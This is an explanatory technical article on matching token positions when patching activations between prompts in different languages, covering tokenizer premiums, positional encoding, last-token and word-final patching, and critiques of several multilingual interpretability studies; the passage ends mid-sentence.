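# Matching token positions for activation patching between languages

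## Activation patching, and why a change of language disturbs it

Activation patching, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given output. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt, saves some of the numbers the model computes, and writes them over the corresponding numbers while the model processes a second prompt. If the answer to the second prompt moves towards the answer to the first, the copied numbers carried information that the model uses. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

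Researchers use activation patching on multilingual models to find out whether a model handles two languages, such as English and Japanese, with the same internal machinery. To do this, they need to know which number in one run corresponds to which number in the other. The match is obvious when two English prompts differ by one word. When the prompts are an English sentence and its Japanese translation, the researcher has to adopt a rule for matching them, and the rule affects the result.

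### Tokens and the residual stream

A program called a tokenizer first cuts a text into tokens, the units that the model reads. A token may be a whole word, part of a word (a subword), a character, or a single byte. Most current tokenizers learn their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure, which starts from a small base vocabulary and repeatedly merges pieces that often occur together in a training corpus. The byte-level version starts from the 256 byte values, so it can represent text in any script. Frequent strings end up as one token, while rare ones stay in pieces. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, ran the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" through six tokenizers. The Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3 tokenizers cut it into four tokens, and the Qwen3 tokenizer cut it into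 nine.

Every token occupies a position, numbered from the left. For each position a transformer, the network design behind most language models, keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) and updates it layer by layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, describe the update. From layer $j$ to layer $j+1$ it is

$$h_i^{(j+1)} = h_i^{(j)} + f_{j+1}\big(h_1^{(j)}, h_2^{(j)}, \dots, h_i^{(j)}\big)$$

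Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_{j+1}$ is the function the next layer computes. It usually consists of attention, which brings in information from other positions, followed by a small network that transforms each position separately. The list inside the brackets stops at $i$ because attention in these models only reaches leftwards. For example, the vector at position 4 depends only on tokens 1 to 4. After the last layer, the vector at the final position is used to compute the probabilities for the next token.

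### Copying a state

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with two prompts about landmarks. The donor prompt is "The Louvre is in", and the recipient prompt is "The Colosseum is in". (Many papers call them source and target, or source and destination.) The researcher runs the donor and saves its internal states, then runs the recipient, replaces its state at one layer and position with the donor's, and lets the run continue. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measures the effect as the probability of the donor's answer, here "Paris", in the patched run minus its probability in an unpatched run of the recipient. The researcher then repeats this for other layers and positions.

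In symbols, a patch is an assignment. With $D$ for the donor and $R$ for the recipient:

$$h_i^{(j)}(R) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(j)}(D)$$

The recipient and donor use the same layer $j$, but the position is $i$ in the recipient and $i'$ in the donor. The position map is the rule that gives $i'$ for each $i$ the researcher wants to overwrite.

If the prompts differ by one token, each position maps to itself ($i' = i$). *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) patches between two English prompts, one about a linguist and one about an actor, so it can refer to the "analogous" activation without further explanation. In its results, the copy changes the answer in early layers when it lands on the subject, and in late layers only when it lands on the final token. A patch at the right layer can therefore have no effect if its position is wrong.

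*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information sits elsewhere. This is a reasonable first interpretation when the prompts are nearly identical, although Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if a behaviour needs two components together, restoring only one has no effect, even though damaging either would break the behaviour. Between languages, the output may also stay unchanged because the donor state contained the information but the map put it in the wrong position.

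Trivial maps can fail within one language too, because names such as "France" and "Saudi Arabia" are unlikely to have the same number of tokens. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) uses one index for the whole range of tokens that names an entity. This shortens the notation, but the experimenter still has to decide how to patch a range of three tokens into a range of two. Heimersheim and Nanda propose an Italian donor for the English Colosseum prompt, to locate where the model stores the language of the text, but they don't specify how to pair the positions.

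### The capital of France in three languages

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) patched between prompts about 30 countries and their capitals in six languages. Three of their prompts are the running example here: "The capital of France is", "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist" and "フランスの首都は". The Japanese prompt, *furansu no shuto wa*, consists of "France", a possessive particle, "capital" and a topic particle. The token splits below are illustrative, and real tokenizers will differ.

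| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | The | capital | of | France | is | |
| German | Die | Haupt | stadt | von | Frankreich | ist |
| Japanese | フランス | の | 首都 | は | | |

A patch is informative only if the two prompts have different answers, so suppose the English donor prompt is about Italy, with "Italy" as the fourth token. A successful patch would then shift the model's output on the German prompt from Paris towards Rome.

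With a German prompt, copying each position to the same position puts the state of "Italy" on "von" and the state of "is" on "Frankreich", and leaves "ist" without a donor. A difference of one token is enough to spoil the experiment. Counting from the end of the prompt puts "Italy" on "Frankreich", as it should, and "capital" on "stadt". But it also puts "The" on "Haupt", and it works only because the German prompt keeps the English word order.

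The positions don't line up in Japanese. Counting from the end pairs "Italy" with 首都 ("capital") and "capital" with フランス ("France"). Equal token counts wouldn't fix this. If a tokenizer split フランス into two tokens, the Japanese prompt would have five tokens, like the English one, but its fourth token would still be 首都, where the English has "Italy".

Suppose the researcher matches the words correctly and copies the state of "Italy" to フランス. The two states still differ in their left context. When the model reaches "Italy" it has already processed "The capital of", and by the middle layers the state at that position may contain something about capitals. At フランス the model has processed nothing else, since the request for a capital comes later in the sentence. The English donor can therefore bring in material that a Japanese state never has at this point. Copying a Japanese donor into the English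 prompt removes whatever the English state had gathered from its left. Whether either change does any harm has to be tested, because the model may still pick up the relation from the token "capital" itself. No position map can remove the difference, because the map determines where a state goes and does not affect what it contains.

This problem is milder in German, where "Die Hauptstadt von" has the same content as the English words. It also grows with depth, because each attention layer can mix more of the left context into a state. Before the first layer, a state reflects its own token and, in some models, its position.

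### How far token counts differ

One extra token in a six-token prompt is a small mismatch compared with those measured between languages. The usual measure is the tokenization premium, which is the number of tokens in a text in one language divided by the number in the same text in English. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) recounts that Petrov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 and found premiums of up to 15. In the same year, Ahia and colleagues counted the tokens in translated sentences using the ChatGPT tokenizer of the time. Languages with their own script, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many tokens as languages in Latin script, while Japanese came close to the Latin level.

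Newer vocabularies have cut some of these premiums sharply. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) puts Hindi at 4.78 times English with the GPT-4 tokenizer and at 1.57 times with its successor, o200k, which came with GPT-4o. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, describe o200k as the tokenizer of OpenAI's current models, and with it they still find a premium of 13.7 for Santali, a language of India, in its Ol Chiki script. Serval's counts on about 2,000 translated news sentences show how much the premium depends on the tokenizer:

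| Language | o200k (OpenAI) | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Tekken (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 1.50 | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Chinese | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

So two laboratories that patch the same Hindi and English prompts, one on a Qwen3 model and the other on a Gemma 3 model, face quite different matching problems. The ratios to English can mislead, because a tokenizer that splits English into more tokens lowers the ratio for every other language. *M-GATE* (2026) gives the example of recent Claude models, whose multipliers are low partly because their English token count is high.

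Better training data will probably not eliminate the differences in token counts. Ahia and colleagues trained tokenizers on parallel text, with the same content in each language, and the counts still diverged. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) also found that parallel training data didn't meaningfully reduce the gap. It attributes most of the gap to how tokenizer design interacts with features of the language, and it narrowed the gap substantially by letting tokens run across spaces. That remedy complicates patching, because a token that covers "of France" has no single counterpart in a language that splits the two.

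An average premium is also a poor guide to where the extra tokens fall. Multiplying each English index by 1.3 won't give the matching German position, because the extra tokens are concentrated in particular words, often long compounds and rare names. A ratio near 1 doesn't mean that positions match either. Chinese under Qwen3 has almost exactly as many tokens as English, but its word order is different. Tokens per word is more directly relevant to a single patch. Ovcharov reports 1.23 for English, 1.76 for German and 2.99 for Finnish, averaged over six tokenizers. A researcher who has found the right word in Finnish will therefore usually still have several positions to choose from.

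### What a moved state carries with it

When a map moves a state from position 4 to position 1, the state may still contain traces of its original position. How serious this is depends on how the model represents token order.

Some models, including GPT-2, learn one vector for each index and add it to the token's own vector before the first layer: $h_i^{(0)} = e(x_i) + p_i$. The position vector $p_i$ thus enters the residual stream, and patching the state of "Italy" from English position 4 into German position 5 can copy $p_4$ as well. The German run then has two places that look like position 4 and none that looks like position 5. An attention head that finds the preceding token by its index may therefore fail to attend from "ist" to the country. Later layers may have transformed or erased the position information, but this is not guaranteed. One precaution is to put a neutral word in front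 of the English prompt so that the country is at position 5 in both languages, although this slightly changes the left context.

Llama models and many others use rotary encoding, which adds no position vector to the residual stream. Attention works with three vectors that each layer computes from the current state: a query at the position that is looking, and a key and a value at each position it can look at. The better a query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the layer brings over. Rotary encoding turns each query and key through angles proportional to its index. Writing $R_a$ for the rotation at index $a$, the match between a query at $a$ and a key at $b$ is

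$$(R_a q)^\top (R_b k) = q^\top R_{b-a}\, k$$

The attention score then depends on position only through the distance $b-a$. If a researcher patches the residual stream, the model computes a new key from the copied state and rotates it for the recipient position. "Italy", moved from English position 4 to Japanese position 1, is therefore treated as being at position 1, three steps before the final は, which is what the researcher wants.

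The exception is a patch that copies keys after the model has rotated them. Text-generation software often stores keys in that form to save computation, so the mistake is easy to make. The copied key of "Italy" would keep the rotation for position 4. Because は is also at position 4 in the Japanese prompt, its attention to that key would be computed as if the distance between them were zero. The researcher can undo the shift by rotating the key back three steps, or avoid the problem by copying the residual stream. The standard design does not rotate values. A rotary model has no explicit position vector for a patch to copy, but its states can still contain indirect traces of position, because earlier layers computed those states from the distances between tokens in the donor prompt and the number of tokens before the copied one.

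### Copying between languages, or comparing within each

Two kinds of experiment are called cross-language patching. In one, the researcher copies a state from a prompt in one language into a prompt in another, as Dumas and colleagues do with translation prompts. Success means that the recipient's later layers can use a state that came from another language. The position map is part of the intervention itself.

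In the other, the researcher never mixes languages. The researcher patches states from an English prompt about Italy into an English prompt about France, does the same with the Japanese versions, and compares the two sets of effects. Matching positions within each language is easy as long as the country names have equal token counts. Comparing the results still requires matching positions across languages. The English results form a grid five positions wide and the Japanese results a grid four wide, so the researcher has to decide that column 4 of the first corresponds to column 1 of the second. Agreement between the grids is also a weaker finding than a successful transfer between languages, because two languages could use the same layers at matching words and still store the country in forms that are not interchangeable.

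Zhou and colleagues ran both kinds of patching, so their results help interpret a gap between the two. Their models were separate, each trained on one language, so they first had to fit a rotation (a matrix that turns one model's vectors into the other's coordinates) on translated sentences. They then copied the state at the last subword of the donor country to the last subword of the recipient country, from a chosen layer up to the top, and counted how often the donor's capital became more probable. Random vectors had this effect in about half of the cases. In the German model, the rate was 98% with a German donor and 85% with a rotated English donor. They chose the starting layer that gave the best results for each target language. With the start fixed at layer 2, the rate for the English donor was about 80%.

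No single model handled both languages, so the experiment can't show how much machinery a multilingual model shares between them. It does show several ways in which a cross-language patch differs from a within-language one. The German donor had the same words to the left of the country as the recipient. The English donor had English words there, came from a model with its own knowledge of capitals, and passed through an imperfect rotation. Any of these differences could account for some of the missing 13 points. The left context differs even more for Japanese, because nothing precedes the country in the Japanese donor or the recipient, while the English donor has "The capital of" before it.

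## Patching only the last token of the prompt

The simplest position map uses a single position. It copies the state at the donor prompt's last token to the recipient prompt's last token, however many tokens come before. If the donor prompt has $n_D$ tokens and the recipient prompt has $n_R$, the patch is

$$h_{n_R}^{(j)}(R) \leftarrow h_{n_D}^{(j)}(D)$$

In the running example, the researcher copies the state of "is" at English position 5 to "ist" at German position 6, or to は at Japanese position 4. The researcher doesn't need to work out which Japanese token corresponds to "Italy", and it doesn't matter how many tokens the country name has.

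Patching only the last token is the most common choice between languages because every prompt has a last token, and only that position can draw on the whole prompt. It is also where the model computes the next token. This method takes less compute than patching every position. In a model with 32 layers, one pair of prompts takes 32 patched runs, whereas testing every position of a 500-token passage would take 16,000.

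In the bare capital prompts, though, the last tokens have different grammatical roles. "Is" and "ist" are verbs, and the name of a city can follow them directly. The Japanese prompt ends with the topic particle は, which writers often follow with a comma. A state that leads to "Rome" in the English run may therefore be patched into a position where the most likely next token is a comma. Researchers avoid this by ending every prompt with the same string.

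### Prompts with the same ending

Multiple-choice questions make this easy. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers, questions from Belebele, a reading test that exists in 122 languages. Their prompt gives a passage after the label "P:", a question after "Q:", four options after the letters A to D, and finally the word "Answer:". In the Italian version, the passage, question and options are in Italian, but the labels and letters don't change. The correct answer is therefore the same token in both languages, such as "D", and the researchers only have to compare the scores that the model gives to the four letters. The last two tokens, the colon after "Answer" and a space, are also the same in both languages.

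A template also works for open questions. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) asked questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish that require two facts in sequence, such as the currency of a given person's country. Each prompt starts with an instruction to answer briefly and ends in "Answer:", and they patched at that final colon. They kept the person's name in English in all five languages, partly to hold its token position steady, so "Stephen Harper" appears in Latin letters in the middle of a Korean question.

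For translation, the cue can be the name of a language. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, show the model five example translations, then a line such as "English:" with the sentence to translate, then a line with only "Swedish:". They patch at the final colon. The word before it differs between prompts, so the matched positions share only the colon and its function.

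With a shared English template, an Italian question that ends in "Answer:" is partly an English prompt, and the English words may lead the model to process it as English. States at the end of such prompts could then be more alike across languages than they would be in wholly Italian text, which would overstate how much of the model's machinery the languages share. Translating the template would test for this, but the prompts would then no longer end in the same string.

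### English states in failing Italian runs

Llama 3.1 8B answered 723 of the 900 Belebele questions correctly in English and 624 in Italian. Ravisankar and colleagues took the 148 questions that it got right in English and wrong in Italian, and tested whether a state from the English run could correct the Italian answer. For each layer in turn, they copied the English state at either the last token (the space) or the penultimate token (the colon) into the same layer of the Italian run. They counted a question as flipped if the correct letter's score overtook those of the other three.

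Patching early layers had little effect at either position. When the colon was patched, the share of flipped questions jumped at layer 14, then fell quickly from about layer 25. When the space was patched, the share rose sharply at layer 16 and kept rising, approaching 100% at the last layer.

The late difference arises because a state copied to the colon can affect the answer only if attention in a later layer carries it to the space, where the model computes its output. Patching at a higher layer leaves fewer layers to do this, and patching the colon after the last layer can't change the next token at all. The fall therefore gives an idea of when attention has moved the needed information from the colon to the space. It isn't evidence that English and Italian states become incompatible in late layers, although a researcher who had tested only the colon might read it that way.

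A patch at the space token, applied after the last layer, replaces the vector from which the model computes its answer, so the Italian run gives the English run's answer whatever the Italian text was. Ravisankar and colleagues had selected questions that the model gets right in English, so they got a flip rate of about 100%, which they call trivial.

They therefore needed a control to find the layers where the English state carries more than the answer letter. For each Italian question, they also patched in a state from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. If the state at some layer encoded only "answer D", this unrelated state would repair the Italian run as well as the state from the English version of the same question.

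At layer 14, at the colon, the matched donor flipped 68.9% of the questions. Ravisankar and colleagues write that 41.2% could flip only with the matched donor, but their graph plots the difference between the flip rates for the matched and unrelated donors. The percentages work out to 102 of the 148 questions flipped by the matched donor and 41 by the unrelated one, a difference of 61. If some of those 41 did not flip with the matched donor, then more than 61 flipped with the matched donor alone, so 41.2% is a minimum for the share that needed the matching question. Ravisankar and colleagues found the same pattern in the other languages they tested. On French questions, the model was also more certain of its answer after a flip with a matched donor than after a flip with an unrelated one.

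So at layer 14, the Italian run can use question-specific information that came from English text. This information could be an understanding of the passage, or it could be the meaning of the chosen answer, such as "in a duel", which the Italian run then matches to its own option D. Either would be evidence of a shared format between the languages, but in the second case the model would have finished interpreting the passage before the researchers copied the state.

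For this reason, I would not accept the paper's conclusion that misalignment in the middle layers is the main cause of the Italian errors.

The English state at layer 14 contains the result of everything the model did with the English passage up to that point. Copying it into an Italian run can repair a misreading of one word at layer 3 just as well as an error at layer 13. The patch therefore shows where a repair is possible, which may be well after the layer where the error arose.

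### How late patches copy answers

The trivial result at the last layer is the extreme case of a problem that affects all late last-token patches. The closer a patch is to the output, the more of the donor's next-token decision it copies. Ravisankar and colleagues describe a Hindi question about a medical student who fails a test by one point. Patching in the last-token state from English corrected the model's answer only at layer 30. They interpret this as copying the next-token decision, because English states from earlier layers had not helped.

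Option letters make the copying harder to notice. If a researcher copies the last-token state from "The capital of Italy is" into the German prompt after the last layer, the model continues with the English "Rome" instead of the German "Rom", which shows that the answer was copied. With option letters, the answer is "D" in both languages, so a copied answer looks the same as one computed independently in the recipient run.

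The result also depends on which answers the researcher counts as successes. If only "Rom" counts, the late patch looks like a failed transfer, and the two languages seem to share less than they do. If "Rome" also counts, the patch looks like a perfect transfer, even though the German run contributed nothing to the answer.

The same problem complicates a result from Kim and colleagues. They patched the attention blocks and the MLP blocks (small networks that process each position independently) separately in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. For each layer, they measured how far the output probabilities moved using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows with any change, towards the right answer or away from it. For MLP patches, the curves of all 20 ordered language pairs nearly coincide, staying close to zero in early layers, climbing steeply after about layer 60 and spiking at the last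 layer. Kim and colleagues find this consistent with the view that MLP blocks store facts in a language-independent form.

Patching itself could produce a curve of similar shape. MLP blocks near the output help select the next token, and the donor's next token is in another language. Overwriting an MLP block should therefore disturb the output in every language pair, most strongly in the last layers, whether or not the languages share a store of facts. The attention curves are harder to explain this way because they differ between language pairs across the middle and late layers.

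### Matched, shuffled and average donors

An unrelated donor with the same answer letter only works for multiple choice. Qian and Scherrer choose donors in a way that also works for translation. They look for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, then copy the last-token state from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. Their main model is Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers.

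Of the 22 contrasts between translation directions, seven have the same target language in both directions, for example Hindi to English as donor and Kashmiri to English as recipient. The patch can't change the output language in these cases, so any gain has to come from the content. Another nine have the same source text but different target languages, as with English to Swedish and English to Norwegian Nynorsk, which isolates the choice of target language. In the remaining six, both source and target differ. Nine further contrasts use Belebele questions that the model answers correctly in one language and incorrectly in another.

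If a patch improves the output, the donor may have supplied the content of the sentence, or only a general signal such as "write English now". To distinguish these cases, Qian and Scherrer compare four patches. In the table, $d_i$ and $r_i$ are the last-token states of the donor and recipient prompts for item $i$ at a given layer, and a bar marks the average over all items of a contrast.

| Donor | Patch | What it takes from the donor runs |
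|---|---|---|
| Matched | $r_i \leftarrow d_i$ | the state for the same sentence |
| Shuffled | $r_i \leftarrow d_{\pi(i)}$, with $\pi(i) \neq i$ | the state for another sentence |
| Mean | $r_i \leftarrow \gamma\,\bar d$ | what the donor states have in common |
| Mean difference | $r_i \leftarrow r_i + (\bar d - \bar r)$ | the average shift from recipient to donor |

The first three overwrite the recipient's state, while the mean difference is added to it. Adding it tests whether a shift in one direction is enough to produce the effect.

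The factor $\gamma$ in the mean donor corrects for a side effect of averaging. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, so their average is shorter than they are. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71. Qian and Scherrer stretch the average back to the typical length of a single donor state:

$$\gamma = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert d_k \rVert}{\lVert \bar d \rVert}$$

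In the example with two vectors, $\gamma$ is 1.41. Length matters because every later layer adds an update to the residual stream, and these updates can outweigh a short vector. Without the correction, a mean donor might fail only because it was too short. Dumas and colleagues, who average donor states over several languages, use no such factor. The states they average all represent the same concept, so they may cancel each other less.

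### English first, content one layer later

The output language changed first. In the six contrasts where the donor translation direction is into English and the recipient direction isn't, patches before layer 15 had almost no effect. Between layers 15 and 16, all four donors shifted the output into English. Qian and Scherrer scored the output with chrF++, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short character and word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Against the English reference, the gain from the matched donor rose from 8.0 points at layer 15 to 28.5 at layer 16, and the gain from the shuffled donor rose from 7.8 to 28.5.

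The shuffled donor came from a different sentence, but it brought the output just as close to the English translation of the recipient's sentence. The content must therefore have come from the recipient prompt, which still contained the source text, and the patch supplied only the language. The mean difference worked about as well, so one direction shared by all sentences is enough to cause the switch.

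Content began to transfer later, at layer 17. In the seven contrasts with a common target language, the matched donor improved the translations by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor made them worse by 2.35. At layer 16, the two had differed by only 0.43 points. The improvement is small, which Qian and Scherrer attribute to the output already being in the right language. The design may also limit the improvement, because they apply the patch only while the model produces its first output token. For every later token, the model goes back to a source sentence that it handles badly.

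The jump was sharper on Belebele, where accuracy on the failing questions with the matched donor rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. Accuracy levelled off at about 0.26 with the shuffled donor and about 0.24 with the mean donor, close to chance for four options.

However, this comparison is weak evidence that the state at layer 17 carries more than an answer letter. A shuffled donor usually comes from a question with a different correct letter, so even if the state carried only a letter, the matched donor would do well and the shuffled donor would be right about a quarter of the time. The share of patched runs that repeated the donor run's own choice rose from 0.30 to 0.80 at this layer, which is consistent with that explanation. The control that Ravisankar and colleagues used, an unrelated question with the same letter, would test whether the state carries anything more. The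 translation results don't have this weakness because they involve no answer letters.

Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiment on two other models and found the same order at different depths:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content from the matched donor | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between closely related targets | 24 | 28 | 24 |
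| Belebele accuracy at the last layer, matched donor | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Belebele accuracy at the last layer, shuffled donor | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The boundary between language and content is less sharp in Llama, where the switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor already has a small advantage at layer 13. The Belebele figures for the last layer also reflect copying. In Gemma, the matched donor's accuracy of 0.87 equals that of the donor runs.

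Ravisankar and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B. Both teams patched the colon after "Answer" and found that question-specific information becomes effective there at layer 14, though they may number the layers differently. Ravisankar and colleagues held the answer letter constant, which makes it less likely that the Llama result consists only of copied letters.

### What the last position leaves out

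Some information can be read at the last token but not changed there. When the donor's target language was not English, fewer outputs switched to the donor's language, and the switch mostly happened at layers 22 to 24. At most 44% of outputs switched with Khmer as the recipient's target and Chinese as the donor's, 12% with Nynorsk and Swedish, and 8% with Ukrainian and Russian. When the donor's target was English, patching at layer 24 still switched 76 to 97% of outputs.

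Yet the last-token state does distinguish the related languages by then. Qian and Scherrer used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the states of intermediate layers, and found that the letters used by only one of two related languages begin to separate at layer 24. Overwriting the state at that point rarely changed the language of the output, plausibly because the patch acts on one position during one step, while the prompt still contains five Nynorsk examples and the word "Nynorsk". An English first word commits the model to English, but a Swedish first word is often also a Nynorsk word, so the model can continue in Nynorsk. Qian and Scherrer warn that a failed patch doesn't show that the signal is absent, since other positions may carry it or several layers may have to change together.

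They also tried patching the source sentence instead of the last token, in the contrasts where donor and recipient translate the same text. This had no effect on the probability of the reference translation, and they used only last-token patching from then on. The result is weak evidence that the positions of the input words don't matter, because this test could hardly have shown an effect. Both prompts contained the same sentence in the same language, so the patch replaced the states of an English sentence with states of that same sentence. The two sets of states differed only because of the examples earlier in the prompts. Copying the states of an Italian sentence onto its Hindi translation would be a different experiment and would need a map between the words.

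A last-token patch shows when information becomes usable at the output position, but very little about how the model processed the earlier words. Suppose the model retrieves the capital at "Frankreich" by layer 8 in the German run, but only at は in layer 14 in the Japanese run. If the answer reaches the last token by layer 16 in both runs, last-token patches will start to work at the same layer, and the two languages will seem to share a mechanism. Last-token patches can also miss similarities between languages. The states of "Italy" and イタリア might be fully interchangeable at layer 8, but a last-token patch at that layer would still fail because information about the country has not yet reached the end of either prompt.

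The last token may also receive only part of the computation. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) concludes from patching XGLM, a multilingual model, that the last token's state contains the function that solves the task. In the running example, this function would be naming a capital, which is separate from the country the prompt asks about.

Zhou and colleagues first patched the last token of the capital prompt at a single layer, then abandoned that approach. Even with a donor and a recipient from the same French model, the log-probability of the donor's capital rose by only about 0.07, which makes the capital about 7% more likely. They attribute the small gain to the narrowness of the patch, which leaves the copied state no room to spread. That can't fully explain a small gain from a patch after the last layer, because such a patch reproduces the donor's output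 exactly. A small gain there would mean that their small French model hardly favours the right capital even without a patch. They moved the patch to the country word, so that the model's own attention had to carry the copied country to the end of the prompt.

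## Patching the last token of a word

Zhou and colleagues took the idea of patching the country word from Dumas and colleagues, who had patched one model on one task, first at the last token of the prompt and then at the last token of the word to be translated (word-final patching). The two experiments produced different outputs, and a researcher who had stopped after the first could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the model stores words.

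The task is to translate single nouns. Each prompt has five worked examples followed by an unfinished line such as *English: "cloud" - Français: "*, which the model should continue with "nuage". The donor prompt asks for a translation from German to Italian and the recipient prompt for one from French to Chinese, with a different noun. If the donor noun is "Buch" (book) and the recipient noun is "citron" (lemon), there are four answers to watch for:

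| | In Italian, the donor's output language | In Chinese, the recipient's output language |
|---|---|---|
| Book, the donor's noun | libro | 书 |
| Lemon, the recipient's noun | limone | 柠檬 |

For each answer, Dumas and colleagues added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin a suitable word, including synonyms from the multilingual dictionary BabelNet. For "shop" in French, they would accept "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique". They used only pairs of nouns whose possible first tokens didn't overlap, so no token could count towards two answers.

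### Three outputs from the end of the prompt

The first experiment used 200 pairs of prompts and Llama 2 7B, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 31. They patched the last token, an opening quotation mark, at one layer at a time. The model still answered 柠檬 when the patch was at any layer from 0 to 11. It answered "limone" when the patch was at layers 12 to 16, and "libro" from about layer 17. The fourth possible answer, 书, never became likely.

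This pattern makes sense if the last token receives the output language first and the noun a few layers later. A patch at layer 12 replaces "answer in Chinese" with "answer in Italian", but attention in the following layers still brings in the lemon from the recipient prompt. By layer 17 the state contains both the noun and the language, so the patch replaces both. A patch could produce 书 only if, at some layer, the last token had the noun but not yet the language. For whole sentences, Qian and Scherrer found that language came before content only for the switch into English, while the choice of a specific other language came after the content. The order may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues point out that *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* found that content came before language in factual recall.

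Patching may have had no effect before layer 12 because the Italian and Chinese prompts produce compatible translation instructions, or because the last token doesn't contain any instructions yet. To find out which, Dumas and colleagues used donor prompts with the same template but random words in random languages, which made the task impossible. Patches from these prompts didn't reduce accuracy up to layer 11 either, so the last token had no information about the translation yet. It mostly marked where the answer goes. When the donor prompt consisted of only a label and a quotation mark, the correct answer became less likely from layer 4 onwards. Early last-token patches can therefore make two languages look compatible just because the prompts share their punctuation.

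In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the "limone" stage was smaller. Dumas and colleagues think these models compute the language and the noun in layers that overlap more.

With last-token patching, "book" only ever came out in Italian. One might conclude from this result alone that a concept can't be separated from its language.

### Moving the patch to the word

In the second experiment, they copied the state at the last token of "Buch" to the last token of "citron". This position map works however many tokens each word has. They also overwrote every layer from a starting layer $j$ to the last layer $L$:

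$$h_{w_R}^{(k)}(R) \leftarrow h_{w_D}^{(k)}(D) \qquad \text{for } k = j, j+1, \dots, L$$

Here $w_D$ and $w_R$ are the positions of the last token of the noun in the donor and recipient prompts. The donor prompt can stop at the noun, because later tokens can't affect earlier states.

When the patch started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model now gave 书 a very high probability. From layer 16, it answered 柠檬 again. In the first experiment, information about the noun began to reach the last token at the same depth, so the two results are consistent. Once the last token has received the information about "lemon", patching the word no longer changes the answer.

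The donor prompt specified Italian as the output language, but the model answered in Chinese. So any information about Italian in the state at "Buch" didn't determine the output language.

### Why the patch covers every later layer

A patch at a single layer inside the prompt can fail for reasons unrelated to language. Suppose the tokenizer splits "citron" into "cit" and "ron", and the researcher patches "ron" at layer 8 only. Layer 9 then updates that position using everything to its left, including the unpatched state at "cit", and may restore some of the original meaning, lemon. Zhou and colleagues say they patch a range of layers because later layers can suppress a patch in this way. Dumas and colleagues patch a range because the noun seems to reach the prompt's last token over several layers, roughly 16 to 20. Each of these layers takes its information from the word's state at that depth,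 so if that state has partly reverted, the last token gets a mixture of the original and patched meanings.

Overwriting all later layers solves both problems, but it changes what a successful patch shows. A patch that starts at layer 0 also replaces the states at layers 16 to 20, which are probably the ones that matter for the answer. Its success is therefore not evidence that German and French states are interchangeable at layer 0, where the state is little more than the token "Buch" itself. Patches that start anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15 all replace these same later states, so their high probabilities are a single result, and the informative part of the curve is where the probabilities drop.

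The recipient run also does not need to continue processing the German word at that position, because the donor run has already done all of it. The experiment tests whether later positions can use the finished German states. A single-layer patch would test whether the recipient run can take over halfway, but the state might revert. A third option is to overwrite only a window, such as layers 16 to 20. If the output were still 书, the earlier layers would not be needed to explain it.

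### Averaging the donors

The answer 书 is consistent with two accounts of how the model translates. In the first, the state at the word is a sum $z_C + z_\ell$ of separate parts for the concept $C$ and the language $\ell$, and the model needs one procedure for each output language to turn $z_C$ into a word.

In the second account, concept and language are entangled, so the state represents book-in-German as a unit and the model needs a separate procedure for each pair of languages. The model could still answer 书, because it might apply its German-to-Chinese procedure to a German state patched into a French prompt.

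To tell the accounts apart, Dumas and colleagues replaced the single donor with an average over $k = 5$ donor prompts $D_1, \dots, D_5$ for the same noun:

$$h_{w_R}^{(m)}(R) \leftarrow \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_{w_{D_i}}^{(m)}(D_i) \qquad \text{for } m = j, \dots, L$$

The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. If concept and language are separate, the average is

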